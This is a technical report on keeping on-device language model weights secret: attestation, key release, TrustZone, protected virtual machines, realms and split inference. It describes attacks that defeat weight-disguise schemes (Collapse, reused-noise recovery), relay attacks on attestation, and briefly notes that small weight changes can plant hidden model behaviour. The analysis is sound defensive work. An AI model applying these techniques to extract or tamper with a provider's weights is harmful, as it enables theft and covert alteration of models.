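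Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* recommends Play Integrity over direct key attestation because Google handles problems with keys and changes of root certificate. Play Integrity also offers signals that a certificate lacks, such as whether the device has made unusually many requests, whether the provider flagged it before a reset, and whether Google has found malware on it. However, the provider must rely on Google's judgement and cannot check it against the underlying evidence. GrapheneOS says that Play Integrity still passes some cheap phones whose hardware attestation does not work. GrapheneOS has a stake in the matter, but a provider could test the claim by requesting both a Play Integrity verdict and hardware attestation from the same phones.

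### Apple App Attest

Once Apple has certified an app's key, the provider's server checks the certificate by following the steps in Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*. The server verifies the certificate chain up to Apple's root, then hashes its challenge together with the device's data and compares the result with a value in the certificate. It also checks the app's version, a hash of the app's identifier, and a code that distinguishes an App Store copy from others, such as a development build.

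After that, the app can sign individual requests with the same key. Each signature includes a counter that must be higher than the last one the server accepted. If the server has already accepted counter 17, it rejects another request with that number as a possible replay.

Apple's list has no field for an iPhone's patch level or boot state. A provider can confirm that its own app is unmodified, but it has to rely on Apple for the condition of the operating system. Apple says that App Attest cannot definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system, and it presents the service as one input to a risk assessment.

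App Attest became available on Macs with macOS 27, according to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026). Because Mac owners can turn off some of the system's protections, the server also has to check a hash of the key's access policy, which is in the certificate. Apple tells developers to trust only the value for a Mac with both System Integrity Protection and full security mode on.

### PCs, protected virtual machines and realms

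On a PC, the provider can ask the TPM for a quote, a signature over a nonce and a digest of the chip's registers. The PC also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recalculates the chain of hashes from the log. If the result matches the signed registers, nobody has altered the log since the PC recorded it, and the verifier can then judge each entry separately.

The log matters because PCs vary so much. Suppose the PCs in use have 200 firmware versions, 20 bootloaders and 50 kernels. They could produce 200 × 20 × 50 = 200,000 different final values, but with the log, the verifier needs only 270 individual hashes. Keeping that list current still takes steady work, and an unfamiliar hash may belong to an update released the day before.

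None of these systems proves that a particular program is running inside a phone's TEE. Ménétrey and colleagues found that Arm TrustZone, a widely used hardware basis for TEEs on mobile devices, has no built-in remote attestation, although researchers have designed protocols that add it. Android key attestation covers only a key and the phone's boot state, so the provider cannot use it to show that an unmodified inference program has loaded into the TEE.

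Protected virtual machines come closer to what the provider needs. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and separates one system's memory from another's, isolates the virtual machine from Android. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware*, the first code to run in the virtual machine is always firmware that the hypervisor loads from protected memory. Because Android is untrusted, the firmware checks how Android has set up the virtual machine and verifies the signature on the guest system's kernel. It stops the startup if any check fails.

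If the checks succeed, the firmware derives new secrets for the guest through a scheme called DICE. In simplified form, each layer calculates

*S*ₙ₊₁ = KDF(*S*ₙ, H(code, configuration, signing keys, mode)),

where *S*ₙ is its own secret and KDF is a function that derives one key from others. Different code produces a different secret, so a modified guest cannot take over the identity of the original. Each layer also adds a certificate to a chain, which the phone uses for remote attestation. The chain reflects whether the guest allows debugging, which would matter to a provider because a debugger might be able to read the weights. It should also reflect whether the phone enforces secure boot. The evidence therefore describes the hypervisor and the guest, and it should stay accurate even if an attacker has taken over Android.

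Realms apply a similar idea with more support from the processor. In Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, the attestation evidence has one part that describes the platform, including its firmware, and another that contains the realm's initial measurement and the verifier's challenge. Ménétrey and colleagues left realms out of their 2022 comparison because no available processor supported them. The Android Open Source Project's documentation already allows for protected virtual machines that run as realms.

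| System | Who verifies | Does the provider see the raw evidence? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | The provider's server | Yes | The key, boot state and patch levels; the app's identity as Android gives it |
| Play Integrity | Google | No, only verdicts | The device, the app, its installation and optional risk signals |
| Apple App Attest | Apple certifies the key; the provider's server checks the certificate and app fields | Partly | The key and the app; on Macs, also security settings |
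| TPM quote | The provider's server or a service it chooses | Yes, with the log | Firmware, bootloader and whatever later stages measure |
| Protected virtual machine | The provider's server, through a certificate chain | Mostly, as identities of software layers | The hypervisor, the firmware and the guest system |
| Realm | The provider's server or a service it chooses | Yes | The platform's firmware and the realm's contents |

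### How many apps use attestation

Google shut down SafetyNet, the predecessor of Play Integrity, in January 2025. Three months later, for *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) collected 125,421 Android apps and searched them for traces of either service. Their sample included apps with at least a million downloads; banking, cryptocurrency and government apps; games; and 20,000 randomly selected apps. Before searching, they built small test apps to find text markers that survive when a developer's tools scramble the code.

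Roughly 90% of the apps in each group contained neither SafetyNet nor Play Integrity. Among popular apps, 13.3% referred to at least one of them. About 9% of popular apps referred to Play Integrity, compared with about 2% of the random sample. Banking apps did little better than average, with 89.7% using neither service. Of the banking apps that contained either, 75.8% had only SafetyNet, which no longer worked. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never depended on SafetyNet for anything important or let users through when the check fails.

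They also examined earlier versions of 814 government apps. Nine apps had moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity, seven had removed SafetyNet without replacing it, and 90 still referred to SafetyNet alone. More than half of the government apps had not received an update in over two and a half years.

Next, MacDonald and Herwig decompiled 7,334 apps with Play Integrity markers into readable source code and found code that calls the service in 6,281 of them. Much of it came from outside libraries, especially Google's own login and anti-bot components. They conclude that most attestation originates in third-party packages, though their counts are a little more mixed. Of the 6,281 apps, 4,418 had relevant code both in outside libraries and under the developer's own name, 1,721 had it only in libraries, and 142 had it only in the developer's code.

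The origin matters because a check inside a login library mainly protects the login service. A provider could include such a library and still send its 8 GB file to any device that requests it.

A text marker may belong to unused code, and the study cannot show whether a developer's server acts on the verdict. The search also left out direct key attestation, though the earlier studies of that feature also found few users.

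Google says that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Part of that difference may come from developers who take security more seriously in general. AttestLens found that 86.0% of banking apps that call Play Integrity also look for signs of a modified phone, compared with 51.6% of other banking apps.

### Evidence from another phone

In a relay attack, one device makes the request and another produces the evidence. A thief's computer can forward the provider's challenge to an uncompromised phone, as it can with device authentication, and every field in the phone's evidence passes verification. The IETF therefore requires a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes, so that a verifier does not accept claims from a different, more trustworthy environment.

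Checking the app's signing certificate stops the simplest relays, because a different app on the healthy phone has a different certificate. That protection depends on Android reporting the app's identity correctly. If an attacker has taken over the running system through a flaw that leaves no trace in the boot fields, they can use the phone to produce attestations for many other devices. Apple also warns that one compromised device could sign requests for many modified copies of an app.

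The usual defence is to bind the evidence to a session key. The attested software creates a new key pair for the session and keeps the private key. Instead of signing the plain nonce *n*, the hardware signs H(*n* ‖ *pk*ₛ), where *pk*ₛ is the session's public key. The server recalculates this hash and encrypts its reply with *pk*ₛ. The thief's computer can still pass messages along, but it cannot read the reply. If it substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches. Ménétrey and colleagues describe a version of this for Intel's SGX processors, in which the protected program creates a public key and the processor's signed evidence covers a hash of the program's response.

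Binding works only if the evidence also covers where the private key and the decrypted data are kept. If the server encrypts a secret for a key in an Android phone's TEE, only that phone can decrypt it. But the TEE then returns the result to an app in the ordinary environment, where an attacker who controls Android can copy it and send it anywhere. A protected virtual machine can keep both the session key and the decrypted data inside the software that the evidence describes, so an attacker who controls Android must also break the virtual machine's isolation.

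A stolen attestation key defeats binding, because the thief can sign evidence for any session key. Providers can look for abuse using counts from Apple and Google. Apple's fraud metric gives the approximate number of different keys that App Attest has certified on one device over about 30 days, and the count in Google's certificates covers a similar period. These counts work better against mass fraud than against theft of weights, since a thief who wants the model needs only one successful request.

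### Changes after the check

According to the IETF, a device's state can change immediately after it produces attestation evidence, so a verifier can decide how old the evidence may be but cannot eliminate the gap between attestation and use.

A classic Play Integrity request makes a new assessment each time and includes a nonce from the developer. A standard request is faster because it uses signals stored on the phone, and Google handles replay protection. MacDonald and Herwig note that classic requests can shorten the gap, but they take longer and require more work from the developer. They suit rare and valuable events such as the release of a model.

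An 8 GB model takes about 21 minutes to download at 50 megabits per second, so if the provider's server checks the phone only at the start, its evidence is 21 minutes old when the last weights arrive. One of the IETF's reference designs avoids this by placing an encrypted model on the device beforehand and sending only the decryption key after attestation. Sending the key takes seconds.

Repeated checks can catch some changes made after the first check. If the provider asks for new evidence every 24 hours, and an owner restarts the phone with modified software at a random time, the next check comes 12 hours later on average. Checking a million phones this often takes a million requests per day, or about 12 per second, which is 100 times Play Integrity's default daily limit.

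More frequent checks do not detect changes that the evidence does not cover. Boot measurements record what the phone loaded when it started. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running kernel an hour later, the bootloader is still locked, the system files on disk are unchanged, and the patch level is the same. The phone could answer a new challenge every minute and pass each time, until a signal other than the boot state reveals the attack.

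Rechecking a phone also cannot take back weights already released to it. An uncompromised phone may pass the check in December and receive the decrypted weights, and in March its owner may learn of a new way to read its memory. The provider can refuse the next update, but the owner can still copy the version already on the phone. A service that shows a bank balance can cut off a phone that fails a later check and lose little, but a provider that releases its weights has to consider how the phone might be compromised for as long as those weights are worth stealing.

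### Approved software with a flaw

Attestation identifies the software on a device, but that software can still have security flaws. If version 42 of the provider's app contains a memory bug, every phone running that version produces correct evidence but is open to the same attack. The provider has to fix the bug, release version 43 and then raise the minimum version in its policy. If it does not raise the minimum, the server will keep approving version 42 and an attacker can keep using it.

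The operating system poses the same problem, except that the provider does not write the fixes. Play Integrity's strong verdict allows security updates up to a year old, so a phone can pass with a flaw that became public 11 months ago. A provider that checks certificates itself can set a shorter limit, such as three months, but this excludes phones whose makers release patches slowly. It can also require the minimum patch level that fixes a particularly dangerous flaw as soon as the fix is available, but many users will not have received it yet.

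A flaw in the component that produces the evidence is harder to deal with, because an attacker may be able to make it sign false values. The certificate would then show a recent patch and a locked bootloader on a phone that had neither. The provider cannot detect this from the certificate and has to wait for someone to discover the flaw. Google's revocation list includes "software flaw" as a reason for rejecting an attestation key. A server that checks the list will stop accepting such a phone once Google adds the phone's key.

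## Releasing the model and choosing where it runs

Only the phone's approved software should be able to read the weights, so the provider can send them encrypted and withhold the key until the phone passes attestation. Once the phone decrypts the weights, their secrecy depends on which part of the phone runs the model.

### Releasing the key after attestation

The provider encrypts the weights *W* once with a random 32-byte model key *K*, which produces a file *C* = Enc(*K*, *W*) of about the same size. Any download server can hand out *C*, because it is useless without *K*. A phone can therefore fetch the 8 GB overnight, long before it asks for the key. The release then goes like this:

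1. The protected environment on the phone, such as a TEE or a protected virtual machine, creates a session key pair, *sk*ₛ and *pk*ₛ, and the phone's hardware signs evidence that covers *pk*ₛ, as in the defence against relay attacks.
2. If the phone passes, the server sends *c* = Enc(*pk*ₛ, *K*).
3. The protected environment recovers *K* = Dec(*sk*ₛ, *c*) and then *W* = Dec(*K*, *C*).

An attacker who controls Android can copy both *C* and *c* but cannot decrypt either, because *sk*ₛ stays in the protected environment. Each *c* is less than a kilobyte, so sending the key to a million phones transfers less than 1 GB, compared with 8 petabytes for the weights.

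Every phone receives the same *K*, so anyone who extracts it from one phone can decrypt any copy of *C*. The provider could encrypt the file separately for each phone, but then it could no longer use ordinary download servers that store one copy for everyone. It would also gain little, since an attacker who can read *K* inside the protected environment can probably read the weights there too.

*AnBridge* (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues) implements this design. The app's installation package contains the encrypted model, and a protected virtual machine fetches the key after attestation. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) implements a simpler one, which sends the model itself after attestation, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. The largest model in that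 paper is about 1.2 GB. With an 8 GB model, every phone would have to pass attestation before starting a 21-minute download.

The provider also has to choose between letting the model run offline and keeping control over which phones can run it. Farina and colleagues' virtual machine saves the key and the decrypted model on its own encrypted disk, so the app doesn't need the server after the first launch. But the provider can no longer refuse a phone that would fail a later check. If the phone had to fetch *K* at every launch, the provider could refuse it at any launch, but the assistant would stop working without a connection. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the protected software enforces a validity period or a maximum number of uses. This requires a clock that the owner cannot set back or, for a usage limit, storage that the owner cannot restore from an old copy.

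Old software versions cause a similar problem. A protected virtual machine's secrets depend on its code, so even after the provider fixes a flaw in the guest software, an owner who restarts the old version may recover the old secrets and the saved model. *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026) reports that Android's protection against such rollback is still experimental.

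### Running the whole model in TrustZone

TrustZone gives an Arm processor an ordinary state and a secure state, and its memory controller stops software in the ordinary state from reading protected memory. Phone makers mostly use the secure state for small programs, such as those that guard keys. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, 32 MB of memory is available in OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TEEs, and the provider's model is 250 times that size.

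*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran entire language models in TrustZone, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each. That model is 7.9 GB, almost exactly the size of the provider's model.

The TEE could reserve 8 GB permanently, but ordinary phones have at most 24 GB of memory, so Android would lose a large share of it. If the TEE takes the memory only when the user asks something, it has to prepare the model each time. Wang and colleagues measured this cold start at 11.6 seconds in a simple implementation.

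| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the inference program and read the model's description and vocabulary | 2.3 s |
| Obtain protected memory | Up to 4.2 s |
| Read 8 GB from flash storage | About 4 s at the test board's 2 GB/s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |

Obtaining memory is slow because TrustZone can protect only eight regions, each of which must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. If other apps' data is in the way, Android has to move it first.

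After the cold start, the model has to process the prompt, which it reads as tokens (words or pieces of words). A 512-token prompt took 164 seconds on the main processor alone. The board's neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for matrix arithmetic, was 12.5 times as fast, which cuts the processing time to about 13 seconds, though the cold start would nearly double the total wait.

#### Loading and computing at the same time

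TZ-LLM hides much of the cold start by computing with the early layers of the model while it loads the later ones. This works because a language model always uses its layers in the same order, so the TEE knows which weights it will need next. If a model has *N* layers, and each takes time *l* to load and *c* to compute, doing everything in sequence takes *N*(*l* + *c*). With perfect overlap, it takes about

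*l* + *N* · max(*l*, *c*).

For the 8 GB model, *N* is 32. Each layer takes about 0.28 seconds to load, which includes obtaining memory, reading and decrypting, and about 0.41 seconds to compute for a 512-token prompt. Processing all the layers takes 22 seconds if loading and computing alternate, and 13.4 seconds if they overlap. The real gain is smaller because moving memory and decrypting compete with the model for the same processor cores.

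For a short prompt, *c* is much smaller and the user mostly waits for loading. TZ-LLM therefore keeps some early layers in protected memory between requests if Android has memory to spare. When Android needs memory back, the TEE releases the last of these layers first, so the protected memory remains one unbroken region. TZ-LLM also saves a copy of the inference program's starting state, which avoids most of the 2.3-second setup.

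Android reads the encrypted weights from flash and writes them into the newly obtained memory. The TEE protects that memory before decrypting the weights, so Android handles only encrypted data.

#### Sharing the accelerator

Android apps also need the NPU, for instance to process photographs, so the TEE cannot have exclusive use of it. Android and the TEE could take turns if the TEE had its own full copy of the NPU's driver. But the driver and the parts of Linux it depends on total over 60,000 lines of code, any of which could contain a flaw, and each switch between two full drivers takes 32 milliseconds.

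Wang and colleagues put a small driver in the TEE, with about 1,000 lines of code to start a job and handle its completion. Android's driver still manages the queue and the power supply. When a protected job comes up, the small driver blocks Android's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and then lets the NPU read protected memory. If it granted memory access earlier, an ordinary job still running on the NPU could read the weights. The small driver also numbers its jobs, so a compromised Android cannot repeat them or run them out of order.

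#### Cost and limits

TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that also loads its weights from flash for each request, and it generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These are ranges of averages across four models and three sets of realistic tasks. Other apps slowed by up to 6.7% while the model processed a prompt.

TZ-LLM does much worse when compared with an unprotected assistant that keeps its weights in memory to avoid reloading them. Its overhead on the first token reached 8.5 times in the worst case. The overhead was 2.5 to 3.7 times on a set of conversations with short prompts, but only 8.1% to 21.2% on two sets of tasks with longer prompts. A chat assistant receives many short prompts, so the provider should expect a noticeable delay unless the phone can spare memory for the early layers. Wang and colleagues tested on a development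 board with 16 GB of memory and a fast solid-state drive. A phone may read its storage more slowly and may have to slow down to avoid overheating.

TZ-LLM protects the weights from an attacker who controls Android, but not from physical attacks on memory. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who opened the phone and managed to read its memory chips would find the decrypted weights. This matters more for a model than for most secrets in a TEE, because the likely thief owns the phone and can work on it for months. TZ-LLM also doesn't cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. Its design reveals the sizes of the model's weight matrices and the duration of each accelerator job, which could expose the model's structure but not its weights.

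The provider also can't install a program in TrustZone without the phone maker's agreement. Farina and colleagues note that makers are reluctant to let outside developers in, because a flaw in one program can endanger the others, and that the few programs they accept go through lengthy testing. If the million phones come from ten makers, the provider needs ten agreements. The makers would also have to supply the attestation, since TrustZone has none built in.

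### Running it in a protected virtual machine

With a protected virtual machine, the provider's code does not have to run among the phone maker's most sensitive programs. The hypervisor isolates the virtual machine and the rest of the phone from each other, so a flawed model app cannot easily damage the phone outside it.

Android apps usually run their models in C or C++ code that constantly exchanges data with the app's Java code, and this exchange breaks when the C or C++ code moves into a virtual machine. AnBridge forwards the calls between the two sides, so developers can move existing code with few changes. It adds about 25 KB to the protected program.

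Farina and colleagues tested it on a Pixel 7 Pro with two apps of their own, one that recognises food in photographs and one that checks comments against a social network's rules. The median time to classify an image rose from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, and the time to check a comment rose from 407 to 410. Loading the model for the first time was much slower, taking 765 milliseconds instead of 207 for the comment app, because the virtual machine also copied the model to its encrypted disk.

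The models were only 146 KB and 26 MB, and neither was a language model. At the comment app's rate, a first load of 8 GB would take almost four minutes, but this is an overestimate because some steps, such as fetching the key, take the same time regardless of model size. In a separate test, the virtual machine read a file from Android's storage at 167 MB per second through AnBridge and 74 MB per second through its standard virtual disk. At those speeds, reading 8 GB would take 48 and 108 seconds, respectively, compared with 11 seconds for an ordinary app on the same phone.

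The accelerator is a bigger problem. Farina and colleagues' prototype gives the virtual machine exclusive use of a peripheral for as long as the machine needs it, and they leave efficient sharing of complex devices such as graphics processors to future work. Without an accelerator, a protected virtual machine would probably take minutes to process a long prompt with an 8-billion-weight model, as the board used in TZ-LLM did when it ran the model on its main processor.

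The weights are also only as safe as the hypervisor. Farina and colleagues assume the hypervisor is sound because it is small, and other researchers are working on formal proofs of its correctness. Kuhne and colleagues call it a single point of failure, since one mistake in its memory tables could let Android read the virtual machine's memory. They also argue that phone makers have reasons, including speed and battery life, to leave memory encryption off for Android and its virtual machines. Where encryption is on, Android and every protected virtual machine share one key, so it adds no barrier between them. Kuhne and colleagues propose an alternative that uses realms, but their point about the shared key follows from how Arm's processors work.

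### Running it in a realm

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) provides isolated virtual machines, called realms, that do not require the provider to trust the hypervisor. Android's hypervisor still decides when a realm runs and how much memory it gets, but it cannot read that memory. A small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, checks the hypervisor's requests, and the processor checks every memory access against a table that only the most privileged firmware can change.

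Realms also avoid two of TrustZone's limitations. The phone can reassign memory in blocks of about 4 KB, so it does not need to clear an unbroken 8 GB region. Processors with the necessary hardware also encrypt each realm's memory with a separate key, which protects against someone reading the memory chips directly.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models, including a chat model with 1.1 billion weights, both in realms and in ordinary virtual machines. Running a model in a realm added at most 22% overhead. Part of this overhead comes from interrupts, such as timer signals, which pass through the monitor before the hypervisor handles them.

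They had no real hardware, however, so they counted the instructions a program executed on Arm's official simulator. The simulator does not accurately reproduce memory and cache delays, and they call their figures preliminary estimates. Those delays could matter a great deal for a large language model, which spends much of its time moving weights from memory.

Ozkan and Jeong (2026), two Samsung Research engineers, also used an emulator and reported a similar inference overhead of up to 10% in their talk *From Pixels To Agents*. Loading a model into the realm added up to 90% overhead, because the hypervisor and the monitor repeat a series of operations as they move it in. The engineers cut that overhead by 80% by mapping the model into the realm during the realm's setup, but this works only for one fixed model of known size.

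None of this research used a phone with realms. Abdollahi and colleagues found no compatible hardware of any kind in 2025, and in June 2026 Kuhne and colleagues still had to use a simulator and an older Arm board. If Samsung's engineers were also testing on an emulator that month, phones with usable realms were probably not on sale then. A phone released since may support them, but the provider would need the maker to confirm this for each model.

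Memory would still be a constraint. Ozkan and Jeong consider devices with at most 12 to 16 GB. TZ-LLM's 8-billion-weight model and its working data needed 8.4 GB, which would leave 3.6 GB for everything else on a 12 GB phone. Ozkan and Jeong conclude that realms on phones suit small models for now, and suggest training small add-ons that transfer skills from larger models.

In all of these designs, an app in the ordinary environment sends the prompt and receives the reply. Malware that controls Android can therefore read the user's conversation even if it never gains access to the model's weights.

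### Splitting the work and disguising the weights

Some researchers avoid the need for a protected accelerator by giving an unprotected one disguised weights. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products *XW*, where *X* holds the intermediate values computed from the text and *W* holds a layer's weights. The TEE gives the accelerator a disguised matrix *W̃*, the accelerator computes *XW̃*, and the TEE recovers *XW* from the result. The TEE also handles the lighter steps between these products.

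The conversion has to take little computation. If the TEE adds a matrix of random numbers *R* to the weights, the accelerator returns *XW* + *XR*, and the TEE has to compute *XR* to subtract it. That takes as much work as computing *XW*, so using the accelerator saves the TEE no work. The published schemes therefore use disguises with a simple structure. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces seven schemes to four basic operations.

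| Disguise | What the accelerator sees | How the TEE undoes it | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | *WD*, with each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each column of the result | The direction of every column |
| Reordering | *WΠ*, with the columns shuffled | Puts the columns back in order | Every column, in a different place |
| Sparse mask | *W* + *S*, where *S* is almost all zeros | Subtracts *XS* | Nearly all the weights |
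| Low-rank mask | *W* + *AB*ᵀ, where *A* and *B* have only *r* columns | Subtracts (*XA*)*B*ᵀ | Everything outside an *r*-dimensional space |

For a square matrix with 4,096 columns and *r* = 2, undoing a low-rank mask takes about a thousandth as many multiplications as computing *XW*.

#### Why the directions survive

A small example shows what scaling leaves exposed. Suppose *W* has the columns (3, 4) and (2, −1), and the TEE multiplies them by 2 and 5:

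*W* = [3 2; 4 −1], *D* = [2 0; 0 5], *W̃* = *WD* = [6 10; 8 −5],

where a semicolon separates the rows. For the input *X* = (2, 1), the accelerator computes *XW̃* = (20, 15). The TEE divides by 2 and 5 and gets (10, 3), which is exactly *XW*.

Scaling has changed every number in *W̃*, but (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4), and (10, −5) in the same direction as (2, −1). Only the columns' lengths are hidden. Shuffling the columns would also hide their order, but not their directions.

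The disguise depends on the attacker not having a similar model for comparison. Companies often make a model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes its weights only slightly. If the public model has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (2.1, −0.9), an attacker can use them to estimate the lengths of the fine-tuned model's columns and find their right order.

Masks fail for a related reason. A low-rank mask with *r* = 2 changes a 768-dimensional column in only two dimensions. A sparse mask changes so few entries that a column's direction barely changes. Combining the disguises does not help much either. Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four operations simplifies to (*W* + *S* + *L*)*DΠ*, where *L* is a low-rank mask, so an attack on that form works against all of them.

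Under some conditions, changing a scheme's secret masks more often makes it weaker. The model's weights stay the same, so comparing several disguised versions makes it easier to separate the weights from the masks. Several schemes still change their masks regularly, on the assumption that each change makes what an attacker has learned useless.

#### What Collapse recovered

Zhou and colleagues built an attack called Collapse that exploits these weaknesses, and tested it against the weight disguises from five published schemes. The targets were four models with up to 1.5 billion weights, each fine-tuned from a public model for classification tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The attacker also had labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. The table gives average accuracy on the tasks.

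| What the attacker starts with | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The public model | 62.5% |
| The disguised weights as they are | 39.6% to 41.1% |
| The weights Collapse recovers from the five schemes | 90.3% to 90.6% |
| The real weights | 91.1% |

Collapse still reached 90.0% against all four disguises combined. The disguises stopped a naive thief, who would have done better starting from the public model, but they barely slowed an attacker who understood their structure.

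These results are less conclusive for the provider's model. Classification is easier to copy than open-ended conversation, each accuracy figure comes from a single run, and the models tested have far fewer than 8 billion weights. Collapse also uses the public model to restore the order and lengths of the columns, and an attacker would not have that help if the provider had trained its model from scratch.

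Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise, which mixes columns together and rows together so that no original direction appears on its own. It reduced Collapse to 62.2%, about what an attacker achieves without any weights. They did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general.

Speed is also a problem for split inference. In one prototype, a single block of BERT, a small language model, took 903 milliseconds with the stronger disguise. The graphics processor ran for about 5 of those milliseconds, and the rest went on disguising, transferring and restoring data. Much of that overhead is probably due to the prototype being unoptimised and written in Python, but a faster graphics processor would not have made the block noticeably quicker.

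According to Wang and colleagues, many disguises also don't work on weights stored at low precision, such as the provider's 8-bit weights. TSQP, one of the schemes in the Collapse tests, does work on them, but it requires the provider to train the model in a special way.

#### Noise that the TEE reuses

A provider whose model is not based on a public one may still be exposed. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports a weakness that does not depend on any public model.

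TransLinkGuard, one of the schemes that Collapse defeated, shuffles the weights. The TEE has to shuffle the intermediate values to match, without revealing the shuffle to the accelerator, so it first adds random noise *m* to the values *a*. The accelerator returns (*a* + *m*)*W*, and the TEE subtracts *mW*. Fresh noise every time reveals nothing, but the TEE then has to compute *mW* itself, which is the work that was meant to be handed to the accelerator. In one study of the scheme, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights took 187 seconds to produce its first token with fresh noise.

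The practical shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors *n*₁ to *n*ₖ in advance, store each result *n*ᵢ*W*, and combine them with random coefficients αᵢ:

*m* = Σ αᵢ*n*ᵢ, so that *mW* = Σ αᵢ(*n*ᵢ*W*).

The TEE then has to do only a few additions and multiplications, and the first token arrives in 3.61 seconds. With *k* = 10, the memory for each layer falls from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB.

The shortcut breaks the assumption that the noise is unpredictable. Each vector in this model has 14,336 entries, but every possible *m* lies in the same ten-dimensional space. An attacker who observes slightly more than ten masks can work out that space and separate the noise from the data. Storing more vectors only slows the attack, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory has room for at most about 56.

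Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secret order in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. Their reconstruction was an exact copy that scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version. The same flaw defeats the hidden test inputs that two other schemes use to catch an accelerator returning false results.

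The experiments simulated the protocols and measured speed on a server with an Intel TEE, so the timings do not carry over to a phone. But the weakness is mathematical and does not depend on the hardware. It also leaves the provider with a difficult choice, since fresh noise is too slow and reused noise is unsafe.

#### SLIM

In *SLIM*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang, Guan and colleagues try to improve both security and speed. Their scheme lets disguised values pass through several layers before returning to the TEE, which reduces the transfers that slow other schemes. They report a speedup of up to 13.80 times over earlier schemes.

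SLIM also mixes columns with Householder matrices, which act as reflections. Applying a reflection twice undoes it, so the TEE can reverse it with little computation. With the reflection *H* = [0.6 −0.8; −0.8 −0.6], the earlier example becomes *WH* = [0.2 −3.6; 3.2 −2.6], and neither column points in the same direction as (3, 4) or (2, −1). For the same input, the accelerator computes *XWH* = (3.6, −9.8), and the TEE multiplies this by *H* to recover (10, 3).

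Mixing removes the specific weakness in the 2-by-2 example, and Zhou and colleagues chose a similar remedy. However, they did not test SLIM, which came out before Collapse. SLIM's security claims therefore rest on its resistance to attacks designed for earlier schemes, as the claims for those schemes once did.

### Choosing for a million phones

TrustZone has the best evidence for a model of the provider's size, because Wang and colleagues ran one on a real Arm chip with an accelerator. A provider that makes its own phones, or has a close agreement with a maker, could consider TrustZone now. For other providers, a protected virtual machine is more realistic, but only for a much smaller model until the virtual machine can share the accelerator. Realms offer stronger isolation and would be worth planning for once phones support them.

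Split inference works with the hardware that phones already have, but the accelerator's copy of the weights sits in ordinary memory, where an attacker can save it and wait for a better attack. The provider should use split inference only for a model whose theft it could tolerate.

| Where the model runs | Security | Speed | Memory | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | Keeps the weights from Android; open to physical attacks on memory and flaws in TEE software | First token 5.2–28.3% later if both systems reload the weights; far slower for short prompts if the unprotected system keeps them in memory | 8.4 GB in use, which Android can largely reclaim afterwards | TrustZone, an accelerator that the TEE can control, and the phone maker's cooperation |
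| Protected virtual machine | Keeps the weights from Android; depends on the hypervisor and usually lacks encrypted memory | Up to about 4% slower for the main tasks of two small apps; no measurements for large language models | At least the size of the model | A phone with Android's virtualization framework; no efficient accelerator sharing yet |
| Realm | Keeps the weights from Android and the hypervisor; can also encrypt memory | Up to 22% more instructions in simulation, for models of up to 1.1 billion weights | At least the size of the model; 2 GB for a 1.2 GB model in tests | A processor with CCA, which researchers were still emulating in June 2026 |
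| Split, with disguised weights | Depends on the disguise; attacks have defeated several | 18 tokens per second against 240 unprotected, on a server | Little in the TEE, but the full weights in ordinary memory | An existing TEE and an ordinary accelerator |

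## Checking that the model has not been altered or replaced

A phone that received the correct weights can later run altered or different ones. Malware may overwrite the file, a reseller may install a different model before the sale, or a hardware fault may change a few bits in memory. Model attestation should catch all three cases.

### Why device attestation misses the weights

The measurement in a TEE's signed evidence covers its initial code and configuration, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The code reads the provider's 8 GB of weights later, as data. If malware replaces the weights file on one of the million phones, the boot and app fields do not change, so the phone produces the same evidence as before. Checks on the program's control flow do not detect the replacement either, because the program carries out the same steps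 with different numbers.

The obvious remedy is to hash the weights too and include the hash in the signed evidence. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a TEE hashes the weights once at startup and signs the hash together with the verifier's nonce. Its later statements about individual answers refer to that hash. The hash covers both the base model and its adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. If it covered only the base model, an attacker could swap the adapter without changing the hash.

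A digest of the weights taken at startup remains reliable only if nobody can change them afterwards. Android cannot write to weights held inside a protected virtual machine or a realm. If they are in ordinary memory, an attacker who controls Android can change them after startup, and the phone will keep signing the old digest.

### What a few changed weights can do

Small alterations can ruin a model or give it hidden behaviour. Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reproduced both kinds of damage and then tested a defence in *TrustSeed*, a paper from the DATE conference on chip design.

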